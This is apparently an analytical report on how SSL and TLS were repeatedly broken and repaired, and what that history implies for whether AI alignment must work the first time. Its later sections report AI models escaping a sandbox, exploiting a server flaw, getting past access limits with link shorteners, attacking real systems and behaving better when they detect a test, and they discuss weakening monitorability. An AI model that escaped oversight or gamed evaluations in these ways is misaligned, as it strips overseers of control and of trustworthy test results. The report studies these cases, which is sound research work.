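AES has 128-bit blocks. An attacker who saw 2^40 of them, about 18 terabytes of data, would gain a chance of only 1 in 2^48 from the first term.

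The proof assumes that every record has a random IV, that the message fills a whole number of blocks, and that the MAC is exactly one block long. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 did not meet these conditions, and their padding encodes the message before encryption, like the doubled bits in the artificial cipher. Krawczyk came close to seeing this, since the paper mentions that programmers often encode text for padding or to hide its length, and warns that seemingly harmless changes of this kind "can be fatal". It still concluded that SSL was safe as people used it.

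The lack of theory therefore explains why Netscape chose MAC-then-encrypt in 1996 and why the IETF kept it in 1999, but not why TLS 1.1 and 1.2 still used it five and seven years after Krawczyk had recommended the other order. The IETF's engineers had some excuse, since Krawczyk had concluded in the same paper that their existing design was secure. Van der Merwe thinks, with hindsight, that replacing the construction early would have taken less work than patching it repeatedly. Engineers did not need new theory for most of the other weaknesses. They already knew, for example, that 512-bit keys were short and that RC4's output was biased.

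### The analysis tools of the 1990s

Tools for finding flaws in protocols existed before TLS 1.0 came out. In *Finite-State Analysis of SSL 3.0*, Mitchell, Shmatikov and Stern (1998) used Murφ, a program that searches through every order in which a client, a server and an attacker can act. They started with a simple, insecure exchange and used Murφ to find an attack. They then added the part of SSL 3.0 that prevents it, searched again, and continued until Murφ found no more attacks. They also learned what each field in each message was for, which had been hard to work out from the specification.

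In a model of SSL 2.0, Murφ found the main flaws that had led Netscape to replace it. It also found three problems in SSL 3.0:

- A client and server that both supported SSL 3.0 could resume a session in SSL 2.0.
- An attacker could interfere with a resumed session if programs sent data without waiting for the other side to confirm their Finished messages.
- An attacker could change the choice of algorithms if both sides supported one weak enough to break during the handshake.

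FREAK and Logjam relied on algorithms of that kind 17 years later.

In 1999 Lawrence Paulson of the University of Cambridge published proofs, checked with the theorem prover Isabelle, about an abstract version of the TLS handshake. The work took about six weeks, so time was not a serious obstacle to this kind of analysis.

However, these methods could not have found most of the weaknesses in the table. Mitchell and colleagues assumed that nobody could break the encryption, treated every secret as indivisible and left out probability. Their model therefore excluded attacks that recover a cookie byte by byte, measure timing or collect statistics on RC4. Only three of the eleven weaknesses fall within such a model: export-grade keys, renegotiation and the signature that omits the type of key exchange.

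The 1998 model was too narrow even for those three. It used RSA for all public-key operations, so it could not represent a mix-up between RSA and Diffie-Hellman, and it did not include renegotiation. Larger models were hard to check. Murφ could analyse four or five participants and a protocol of five to seven steps in minutes, but with two or three times as many of either, it could run for many hours or run out of memory. Van der Merwe likewise sees a lack of powerful tools in the five years between the renegotiation attack and Triple Handshake, which revived the earlier attack.

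David Wagner and Bruce Schneier found the omission in the signature in 1996 by reading the specification. Better tools would have helped with complicated handshakes, but they would not have made anyone act on a flaw that was already published.

### Waiting for a working attack

In a 2016 paper, Kenny Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe described the protocol's history up to TLS 1.2 as a cycle of "design-release-break-patch". The working group published a version, researchers broke it, and the group responded with a patch or a change to the next version. In the thesis that develops this analysis, van der Merwe writes that TLS's maintainers and users seemed to need "concrete working attacks" before they dealt with a possible weakness or adopted a safer design.

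Researchers also had more incentive to find flaws after release. They gained the most recognition by breaking a protocol that millions of people used, and the IETF mostly involved them after release. A cryptographer who found a questionable feature in a draft had less to gain than one who used the same feature to steal a cookie ten years later. Users remained exposed until the patch arrived.

This explanation fits the table better than a lack of theory or tools does, because eight of the fixes followed an attack within three years. It also helps explain why early analyses had little effect. Mitchell and colleagues stated that they had not shown how to compromise data in any real program. Van der Merwe suggests that Wagner and Schneier's warning about key exchange may have drawn a relaxed response for the same reason.

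The IETF's standards process was partly to blame for Logjam. The attack also depended on the incomplete signature, which remained in the standard for 22 years after Wagner and Schneier criticised it. Van der Merwe argues that nobody can fault the process for FREAK or Logjam, because TLS 1.1 had already removed the export suites. That is reasonable for FREAK, which depended mainly on bugs in client software, but not for Logjam.

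Engineers had some reason to delay repairs, since a change such as record splitting could cause problems immediately, while the attack it prevented might never happen. But they were wrong to treat the absence of a working attack as evidence that nobody could build one, as they did with the "small timing channel" described in the TLS 1.1 document.

### Old software, too many options and commercial haste

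The IETF fixed some weaknesses before anyone attacked them, but they lasted because people kept using old versions. According to Van der Merwe, this happened because TLS ran on a huge variety of systems, the maintainers of the main libraries were slow to add new versions, and server operators were slow to install them. In February 2018 about 90% of the popular sites in the SSL Pulse survey still supported TLS 1.0. About 3.5% supported SSL 2.0, which SSL 3.0 had replaced 22 years earlier.

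Compatibility also affected the design of new versions, and is why TLS 1.1 and 1.2 kept the old RSA padding format. But it does not excuse some mistakes, such as the IETF's decision to allow signatures based on MD5 alone in TLS 1.2.

Haste explains much about SSL 2.0, which Kipp Hickman designed in three months, but less about later versions. The working group had seven years between TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1, enough time to make larger changes. In 2002, Fox had even complained that companies were neglecting the protocol.

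The protocol's many options created more places for flaws. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, counts more than 300 cipher suites and over 40 sets of elliptic-curve parameters for TLS 1.2. He cites the maxim "there is only one mode and that is secure" in *TLS 1.2 Update for Long-term Support (LTS)* (2026). At least five of the weaknesses in the table were in features that a client or server could have refused to use: export-grade keys, RC4, compression, renegotiation and MD5 signatures.

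Options also made some repairs easier. Browser makers could turn compression off, but chained IVs were part of every CBC suite in TLS 1.0, and browsers took nine years after BEAST to drop that version. The greater danger came from options that nobody removed once they were no longer useful.

### SSH and IPsec had similar problems

SSH, used for logging in to remote computers, and IPsec, used for private networks, help distinguish between these explanations. The IETF standardised both, but neither came from Netscape's race to sell web servers. Both protocols also combined encryption and authentication differently from TLS.

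IPsec used the order that Krawczyk recommended but was still vulnerable because its standards allowed encryption without authentication. Steven Bellovin published attacks on such use in 1996, and in 2007 Jean Paul Degabriele and Paterson showed that the revised standards remained open to attack in that configuration. IPsec's negotiation, like TLS's, let users choose an insecure option.

SSH used chained IVs, as TLS 1.0 did. It resisted Vaudenay's padding attack, but its receivers had to decrypt a length field before they could check the MAC. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Paterson and Gaven Watson used this to recover 32 bits of text from an SSH connection. Each attempt had a 1 in 262,144 chance of success, and each failure ended the connection. A web attacker can overcome such odds with a script that makes the browser reconnect thousands of times, but SSH programs do not normally run untrusted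 scripts. This probably made similar flaws less dangerous in SSH than on the web.

In 2023 researchers found another problem in SSH. An attacker on the network could delete messages from the start of some SSH connections without either side noticing. Gutmann's *The Anatomy of a Dysfunctional Standards Body* cites an IETF draft that would standardise one of the affected ciphers. The draft acknowledges the vulnerability and tells programmers to install a countermeasure first.

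The three protocols encrypted and authenticated data in different orders and had different commercial origins, but all needed repairs after release. So neither Netscape's haste nor its choice of MAC-then-encrypt can be the whole explanation. All three were designed when there was little theory, and their users and vendors were slow to remove old features.

### Gutmann's proposal to repair TLS 1.2

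Gutmann argues that the IETF should have repaired TLS 1.2 instead of replacing it. Since 2016 he has proposed a restricted form called TLS-LTS, for "long-term support". A client and server that both support it signal this with an extension and then follow stricter rules:

- They choose between two main sets of algorithms. One combines ordinary Diffie-Hellman with AES in CBC mode, and the other combines the elliptic curve P-256 with AES-GCM.
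- With CBC, they encrypt first and compute the MAC afterwards.
- The server signs a hash of both complete hello messages, including the cipher suites.
- The master secret depends on a hash of the handshake, which prevents Triple Handshake.
- The Finished message contains a 32-byte value instead of 12 bytes.
- Compression and renegotiation are forbidden.

None of the eleven weaknesses in the table would remain if both programs in a connection followed these rules. This is good evidence that engineers could have repaired TLS with modest changes. Gutmann adds that TLS-LTS already blocked several attacks that researchers discovered after it was first published.

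The proposal is mainly for equipment such as industrial controllers, which may run for 10 or 20 years with few updates. Gutmann writes that TLS 1.3 use in such systems is still "essentially zero", and that some are only now moving from TLS 1.0 to 1.2. TLS 1.2 shares most of its design with the versions these devices already use, whereas TLS 1.3 requires largely new code.

Gutmann also distrusts TLS 1.3 because it is new. *TLS 1.2 Update for Long-term Support* (Gutmann, 2017) predicted another 10 to 20 years of patching, arguing that nobody had any experience with the new protocol. The 2026 version repeats the prediction, but now says there is much less experience with TLS 1.3 than with its predecessors, rather than none. The record of TLS 1.3 so far makes the prediction look too pessimistic.

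#### The quarrel with the IETF

Gutmann blames the way the IETF works. In his slides he says that companies with large travel budgets dominate its meetings, and that sending one employee costs about 10,000 Australian dollars. He once asked people on the TLS mailing list who worked on embedded or industrial systems to identify themselves, and nobody had answered after two weeks. If he is right, the people who decided how to repair TLS mostly worked on browsers and large websites, which can be updated quickly.

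Gutmann's main example is the extension that lets TLS encrypt before computing the MAC. It changed only a few lines of code, but he says the working group's chairs kept blocking it until he called for a vote of no confidence in them. This is his own account, from openly polemical slides. The IETF published the extension in September 2014, 13 years after Krawczyk's paper. Hardly anyone used it after that, so obstruction by the chairs cannot have been the main reason MAC-then-encrypt survived.

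Turner (2024) announced for the chairs, in *Adoption call for TLS 1.2 Update for Long-term Support*, that there was no consensus to adopt TLS-LTS. Participants at an IETF meeting had also opposed adoption in 2017. Turner added that Gutmann could still seek publication by another route, and that the group's decision to stop adding features to TLS 1.2 should not prevent this. Gutmann says the IETF later used that decision as a reason to reject the proposal. In August 2026 the IETF's website listed a revised draft as an independent submission that still needed a response to a review.

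The critics had technical and practical objections. Sheffer (2024), in a reply to the *Adoption call*, complained that the draft did not mention the IETF's existing advice on configuring TLS safely. Gutmann has since added a reference to it. Another participant would probably have supported a list of safe settings, but not changes to the protocol itself. Wouters (2026), who was the IETF official responsible for the working group at the time, explains in *The TLS-LTS draft expires in August 2026* that the IETF usually stops work on an old version to encourage people to move to the new one. He asks when engineers should stop copying fixes from TLS 1.3 into TLS 1.2 and switch to TLS 1.3.

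*New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) sets out the IETF's rule that new protocols must use TLS 1.3. Rich Salz had nevertheless supported adopting TLS-LTS in 2024, so people could favour TLS 1.3 for new systems and still want a safer TLS 1.2 for old ones.

Wouters's strongest objection is that TLS 1.2 is a poor basis for long-term support because it has no post-quantum key exchange. This objection became more serious in December 2026, because the elliptic-curve option in TLS-LTS uses P-256, one of the curves that Filippo Valsorda now suspects are broken or badly weakened. Four months earlier, Gutmann had written that his selection had a good chance of resisting attacks for another ten years. If Valsorda is right, devices that use only the elliptic-curve option and cannot receive updates would be exposed for the rest of their working lives.

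Feisty Duck's *Does TLS have to change constantly to make it future proof* suggests the opposite approach. If TLS changed often, manufacturers could not build devices that depend on one fixed format, and later repairs would be easier to install. Frequent change suits browsers, which update themselves every few weeks, but it does not help the owner of a controller that nobody will update for ten years. Gutmann's criticism of the IETF is most convincing for that kind of equipment.

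### The case for releasing early

Waiting for a sound design would also have left online shoppers without SSL, which Fox credits with making electronic commerce possible. Visa, Mastercard, IBM, Microsoft and Netscape were working on a more specialised payment standard called SET, but SSL was simpler, came from the leading browser company and was open for others to use. According to Fox, "the world couldn't wait" for internet commerce, and SSL ended the SET effort. If Netscape had waited for the theory of 2001, people would have spent years sending card numbers without encryption, using some other hurried protocol, or not shopping online.

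Engineers also learned things from the protocol's use that they could hardly have learned from a specification. Few users ever had the certificates that SSL could check, because issuing one to everybody was too expensive and companies could not agree on who should do it. Browsers later began running scripts from many sources, which let attackers choose plaintext for the browser to encrypt. Server operators copied the same few Diffie-Hellman primes, and browsers retried failed connections with older versions of the protocol. No design team in 1995 could have predicted all of this.

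The attacks in the table appear to have done little known harm. As far as the public record shows, researchers, not thieves, carried them out. Van der Merwe describes their effects as repeated repairs and damage to the protocol's reputation. Criminals usually had easier methods, such as tricking people into typing passwords on fake websites, which TLS does little to prevent, or keeping a victim on an unencrypted page.

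Heartbleed, an ordinary programming error in OpenSSL that researchers disclosed in April 2014, caused better-documented harm. It let anyone read parts of a server's memory, and Canada's tax agency announced that someone had used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers. The error was in OpenSSL's code for an optional TLS feature, and nothing in the protocol's design required it.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none. Someone who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace on the server, and a thief with a stolen cookie looks like the account's owner. Intelligence agencies also have no reason to announce their successes. The National Security Agency may have broken a widely shared 1024-bit prime, which would have exposed far more traffic than any published demonstration.

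The benefits of early release justify the flaws in SSL 2.0 and 3.0 better than they justify leaving known flaws in place in the years that followed. By 2002, online shopping was well established, and researchers had published warnings about chained IVs, padding errors, RC4 and compression. The IETF could have dealt with all four in TLS 1.1 without delaying commerce. But by then it had to persuade the owners of millions of browsers and servers to upgrade, a problem that Hickman did not have in 1995.

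## What the history implies if AI alignment must work the first time

Engineers made TLS secure by repairing it and its predecessor, SSL, over more than twenty years and several versions. Some researchers think the developers of very capable AI will not have the opportunity to make repeated repairs, because the first serious failure could kill everyone or leave people permanently without control.

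### The one-shot claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of this view. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. His standard for success is low, since he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks people could solve the problem in a hundred years with unlimited retries.

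But he expects a deadline as well as a lack of retries. He estimates that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He thinks either constraint alone would be a grave threat.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but he doubts that the lessons will carry over:

- Developers have to train a system where its mistakes are harmless, and it must then behave well where they are not.
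- A more intelligent system has more options, so a problem that developers have patched may return.
- Some problems may appear only at a dangerous level of intelligence. For example, a system might behave well in order to deceive its developers.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare alignment to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but cannot reach once it is in space. They also compare it to running nuclear reactors and to computer security.

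The history of TLS seems to support the claim through an argument like this:

1. TLS became secure through failures that happened after release.
2. Those failures did little lasting damage, so engineers could repair the protocol and try again.
3. The first serious failure of a very capable AI system might do damage that nobody can repair.
4. The developers of such a system therefore cannot rely on the process that made TLS secure.

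For nine of the eleven weaknesses compared earlier, someone had published a warning at least two years before the first attack. The attacks mostly pressured vendors to act on known flaws rather than revealing unknown ones.

The failures did little known damage, partly because researchers could attack the real protocol without hurting anyone. Duong and Rizzo demonstrated BEAST by decrypting a PayPal cookie. The equivalent test of a dangerous AI system would be to run it, which is what Yudkowsky fears.

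The history of SSL and TLS cannot show whether an AI failure would be irreparable. Even if a catastrophic failure could not be repaired, developers could still learn from weaker systems first.

Yudkowsky adds that developers must get several things right at once and that nobody can give them a list of those things. If a protocol's designers had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each of the eleven weaknesses, their chance of avoiding all eleven would be 0.9^11, or about 31%. With a 99% chance for each, it would be about 90%.

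### The case for learning from successive releases

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that alignment must work on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant that nobody can learn from earlier experiments and failures.

Christiano expects developers to keep training AI systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so that alignment never has to hold through one enormous jump. He thinks these systems will be able to speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. People would then have to check the results, and he argues that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than producing one.

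TLS gives this last argument mixed support. Others could usually confirm a claimed flaw by running the attack, but it was much harder to confirm that a repair had left no flaw. OpenSSL's and Amazon's repairs for Lucky Thirteen, for example, both contained new mistakes that nobody noticed at first. Alignment researchers would need the harder kind of check, because they have to know that a system will not fail.

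Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures won't force them to solve it in time. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less. The history of TLS strongly supports their shared view, since Netscape and its successors had a useful product long before they had a sound protocol.

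#### OpenAI's policy and its critics

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases a release policy on a similar view. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all kinds of intellectual work, to arrive in a single leap, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It wants to learn from each release how to make the next one safe, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

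OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and says it may limit riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings. It leaves the criteria for such decisions to a separate document, its Preparedness Framework.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement subtly pushes the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The IETF similarly put the burden of proof on those warning of danger when it left a timing leak in TLS 1.1 because it did not believe anyone could exploit it. That mistake was tolerable because engineers could patch their libraries after the Lucky Thirteen attack.

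None of these writers bases an argument on the history of TLS. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest by discussing computer security in general. This report extends the writers' arguments, and the 2026 evidence about AI models, to TLS.

### Failures that developers caught in 2026

Two reports from 2026 support iterative deployment. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. In one case it broke out of its sandbox, a restricted environment, to post results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

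In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that its Claude models had done the following:

- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

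Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Both companies learned from these failures and nobody suffered serious harm, but the failures became known only after a model had acted on real systems. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers must also monitor a model and be able to pause it. That is good advice for a model that people can pause, but for a system intelligent enough to escape control, limited internal use would already be the first critical try.

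### Wentworth on when iteration fails

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that people will probably survive if this method works for alignment, so researchers should concentrate on the cases in which it doesn't. The best-known cases are a sudden jump in capability and deliberate deception by an AI system, but he considers some duller ones more robust.

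Developers may hide problems from themselves. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. They make the program stop reporting errors, so it fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, has the same effect. It rewards good behaviour, but also bad behaviour that the raters don't notice.

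Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator, and nobody thinks to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb. The harm from leaded petrol took decades to show and would not have appeared in a laboratory.

The 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman primes that many servers shared are a close parallel to leaded petrol, because the size of the risk could not be measured from a single case. Testing one server would not have revealed how many others used the same prime. Researchers had to scan the whole internet to see how much traffic an attacker could expose with one calculation against a shared prime.

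Some TLS repairs also hid a symptom without removing its cause. After attacks on RSA and CBC padding, engineers concealed the result of the padding check, but researchers kept finding new ways to recover it, as late as 2018. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that patched problems can return. But TLS engineers hid the result from attackers, and the standards described the weakness openly. A training method that hides a model's faults from its developers would be worse, because they would not know anything was left to repair.

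### Harm that nobody can undo

Most failures of TLS are local and reversible. A website can cancel a stolen cookie and replace an exposed key. But the protocol does have one kind of irreversible failure, because a website cannot make a conversation secret again after someone has decrypted it.

Browsers and servers began using post-quantum key exchange before anyone had built a quantum computer large enough to break the existing methods, because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Post-quantum authentication was less urgent, because a future quantum computer cannot impersonate a server in a connection that has already ended.

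The move to post-quantum cryptography is the best evidence from TLS that an industry can act before the first failure when waiting would make the harm permanent. But the industry had unusually good information. Mathematicians had known since 1994 how a quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie-Hellman, and NIST had standardised a replacement. Alignment researchers have neither an exact description of the failure nor an agreed replacement for current training methods.

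Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It lists as one limitation of its analysis that a model's capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Claude's known failures have been survivable. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. It called the actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept working on their assigned exercises, did not coordinate with other copies and did not try to conceal evidence. When researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The lack of attempted concealment is encouraging, but it does not show how a much more capable model would act.

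### A system that may recognise a test

TLS engineers defended against attackers outside the protocol. The protocol behaves the same way in a laboratory as on the web, so AlFardan and Paterson could study the Lucky Thirteen attack on three computers and a network switch. An AI system, by contrast, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published findings on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). This does not prove that the model changed its behaviour.

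A small experiment gives more direct evidence. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
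| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both cases but responded far more strongly to being told about the test. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic's own tests suggest the same thing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an analysis that looked inside the models for signs of what influenced their choices. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether this awareness made the model look better or worse.

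The opposite mistake is also possible. In July 2026, during a test at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

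Developers also use other AI systems to monitor a model's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's summary of the work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that "alignment is not solved" and that oversight is therefore becoming more important. Iteration depends on seeing failures, so the decline in monitorability is the strongest evidence from 2026 for the view that alignment must work the first time.

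AI developers have an advantage that TLS engineers lacked. As Christiano points out, they can deliberately shape a model through training. The IETF had no influence over the aims of the people who attacked its protocol.

### Stating what success means

The designers of TLS could state their goals precisely enough for a program such as Tamarin to search for violations.

Alignment researchers have no comparable statement of what an AI system should do. Wentworth argues that working out what people want is central to the problem, and that trial and error cannot settle it. OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour and invites comments on them, but people have to judge whether a model follows such rules in a new situation. Yudkowsky's minimum requirement, that some people survive, is much easier to state, but nobody can test it directly.

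A clear goal was not enough to make TLS secure. Everyone agreed in 1995 that an eavesdropper should not be able to read a credit card number, but later proofs of secrecy left out padding, timing and compression, and attackers exploited all three. Alignment researchers start with a vaguer goal, so they have more ways to overlook something.

### Acting on a warning

Critics of TLS could often point to the exact flaw. In 2002 Moeller identified chained IVs as a weakness, explained how an attacker could use them to test a guess about the plaintext, and proposed a fix. Warnings about AI usually describe a type of failure, such as deception, without showing which step in training would cause it.

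Yudkowsky thinks many problems will appear too late for anyone to study them safely. He bases his estimate on one example, deception by a very capable system. He admits he is guessing that deception appears about as early as a typical problem, which would mean about half of the problems appear even later. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems, and if they don't, the later problems hardly affect the outcome.

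The history of TLS supports Christiano's view that researchers can foresee failures. Rogaway warned about predictable IVs in 1995, long before browser scripts made the BEAST attack practical. But vendors waited for a working attack before fixing the flaw, which supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about the outcome. If AI developers waited for an irreversible failure before acting, they would be too late to prevent it.

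Researchers can try to get around this by producing dangerous behaviour early, in models too weak to do serious harm. Yudkowsky accepts that this could help if researchers predict all the important problems, reproduce them in a weaker system and find solutions that still work in a stronger one. TLS researchers had an easier task because they could test attacks and repairs on the software people were using.

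### Withdrawing a bad version

AI companies can withdraw some products much more easily than the IETF could withdraw a protocol. Many servers still accepted SSL 2.0 two decades after its replacement because thousands of operators had to change their own settings. A company that runs a model on its own computers can end access on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026.

A developer loses this advantage once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define what the model has learned, because anyone can then keep a copy. OpenAI says that before publishing weights, developers should consider how a malicious person could modify the model. A sufficiently capable system might also remove the advantage by copying itself to other computers. Yudkowsky lists unauthorised access to other machines among the abilities that would make a system dangerous.

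Other developers' choices can also put a careful developer at risk. In the DROWN attack, a badly configured mail server could expose a secure website that used the same key. The website's operator could at least get a new key. Yudkowsky argues that building a safe but weak AI system gives a developer little protection, because someone else will later build a stronger one.

### Whether TLS 1.3 supports optimism

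TLS 1.3 shows that analysts can find serious flaws before release, but not that a team can succeed on its first attempt, because it was the sixth public version of the protocol. Attackers had already exploited most of the features that its designers removed, and the designers had tools and habits that researchers had developed while studying the earlier failures.

This history supports optimism about AI only if developers can learn about the first dangerous model from today's models, as the designers of TLS 1.3 learned from SSL 2.0 through TLS 1.2. The lessons carried over well in TLS because version 1.3 sent similar messages and faced similar attackers. For instance, the flaw that Tamarin found in the delayed login feature closely resembled the Triple Handshake attack. Christiano expects similar continuity between today's AI models and dangerous ones, but Yudkowsky expects a break.

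The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 show what such a break might look like. If Valsorda is right that they affect 256-bit elliptic curves, a defence that had withstood human attackers for decades failed once researchers could use more capable AI models. Yudkowsky fears the same for alignment methods. The outcome was still manageable, because the companies that found the weaknesses wanted to help and many browsers and servers already supported a replacement.

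The review of TLS 1.3 was also more open than the testing of AI models. Anyone could attack the IETF's drafts, whereas outside testing of an AI model before release depends on the developer's cooperation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released that model without giving it to AISI, the first time it had released a model without doing so. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release.

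Even the open review of TLS 1.3 did not reveal that old network equipment would block the new protocol. Engineers learned this by trying drafts on live connections. Such trials are safe only if their failures can be reversed, and in this case engineers could turn a draft off when school laptops stopped working.

### How much time alignment may need

Twenty-three years passed between Netscape's release of SSL 2.0 and the IETF's publication of TLS 1.3. That interval doesn't predict how long alignment will take, because much of it was not spent on research. Paulson took about six weeks to prove properties of the TLS handshake, and Duong and Rizzo took weeks to write the program that turned a known weakness into BEAST. The median delay between warning and attack was 11 years, and for most of that time few people worked on the problem.

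How much AI could help depends on how much of the delay is research and how much is waiting for someone to act. Suppose a repair takes one year of research and ten years of waiting. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the repair still takes 10.1 years. If developers act at once, it takes one year, even without AI. With ten years of research and one of waiting, faster research would cut the total to two years, while acting at once would cut it only to ten.

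TLS was mostly like the first case, but alignment may be more like the second, because researchers still lack the precise goals and proven methods that cryptographers had by the early 2000s. Christiano notes that society has put very little total effort into alignment, so nobody yet knows how hard it is.

The time available to solve alignment may be short. Christiano expects AI to go from having large effects on the world to completely transforming it within years, possibly months. Yudkowsky allows two years between when the first developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI and when several others do. The designers of TLS 1.3 needed four years, even though they understood the protocol's goals and past failures well. AI may speed up alignment research, but it also speeds up the work that makes models more capable.

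Slowing AI development would give researchers more time, but the history of TLS suggests that they would also need a reason to use it. The IETF had seven years between TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 and still left several published weaknesses in the new version.
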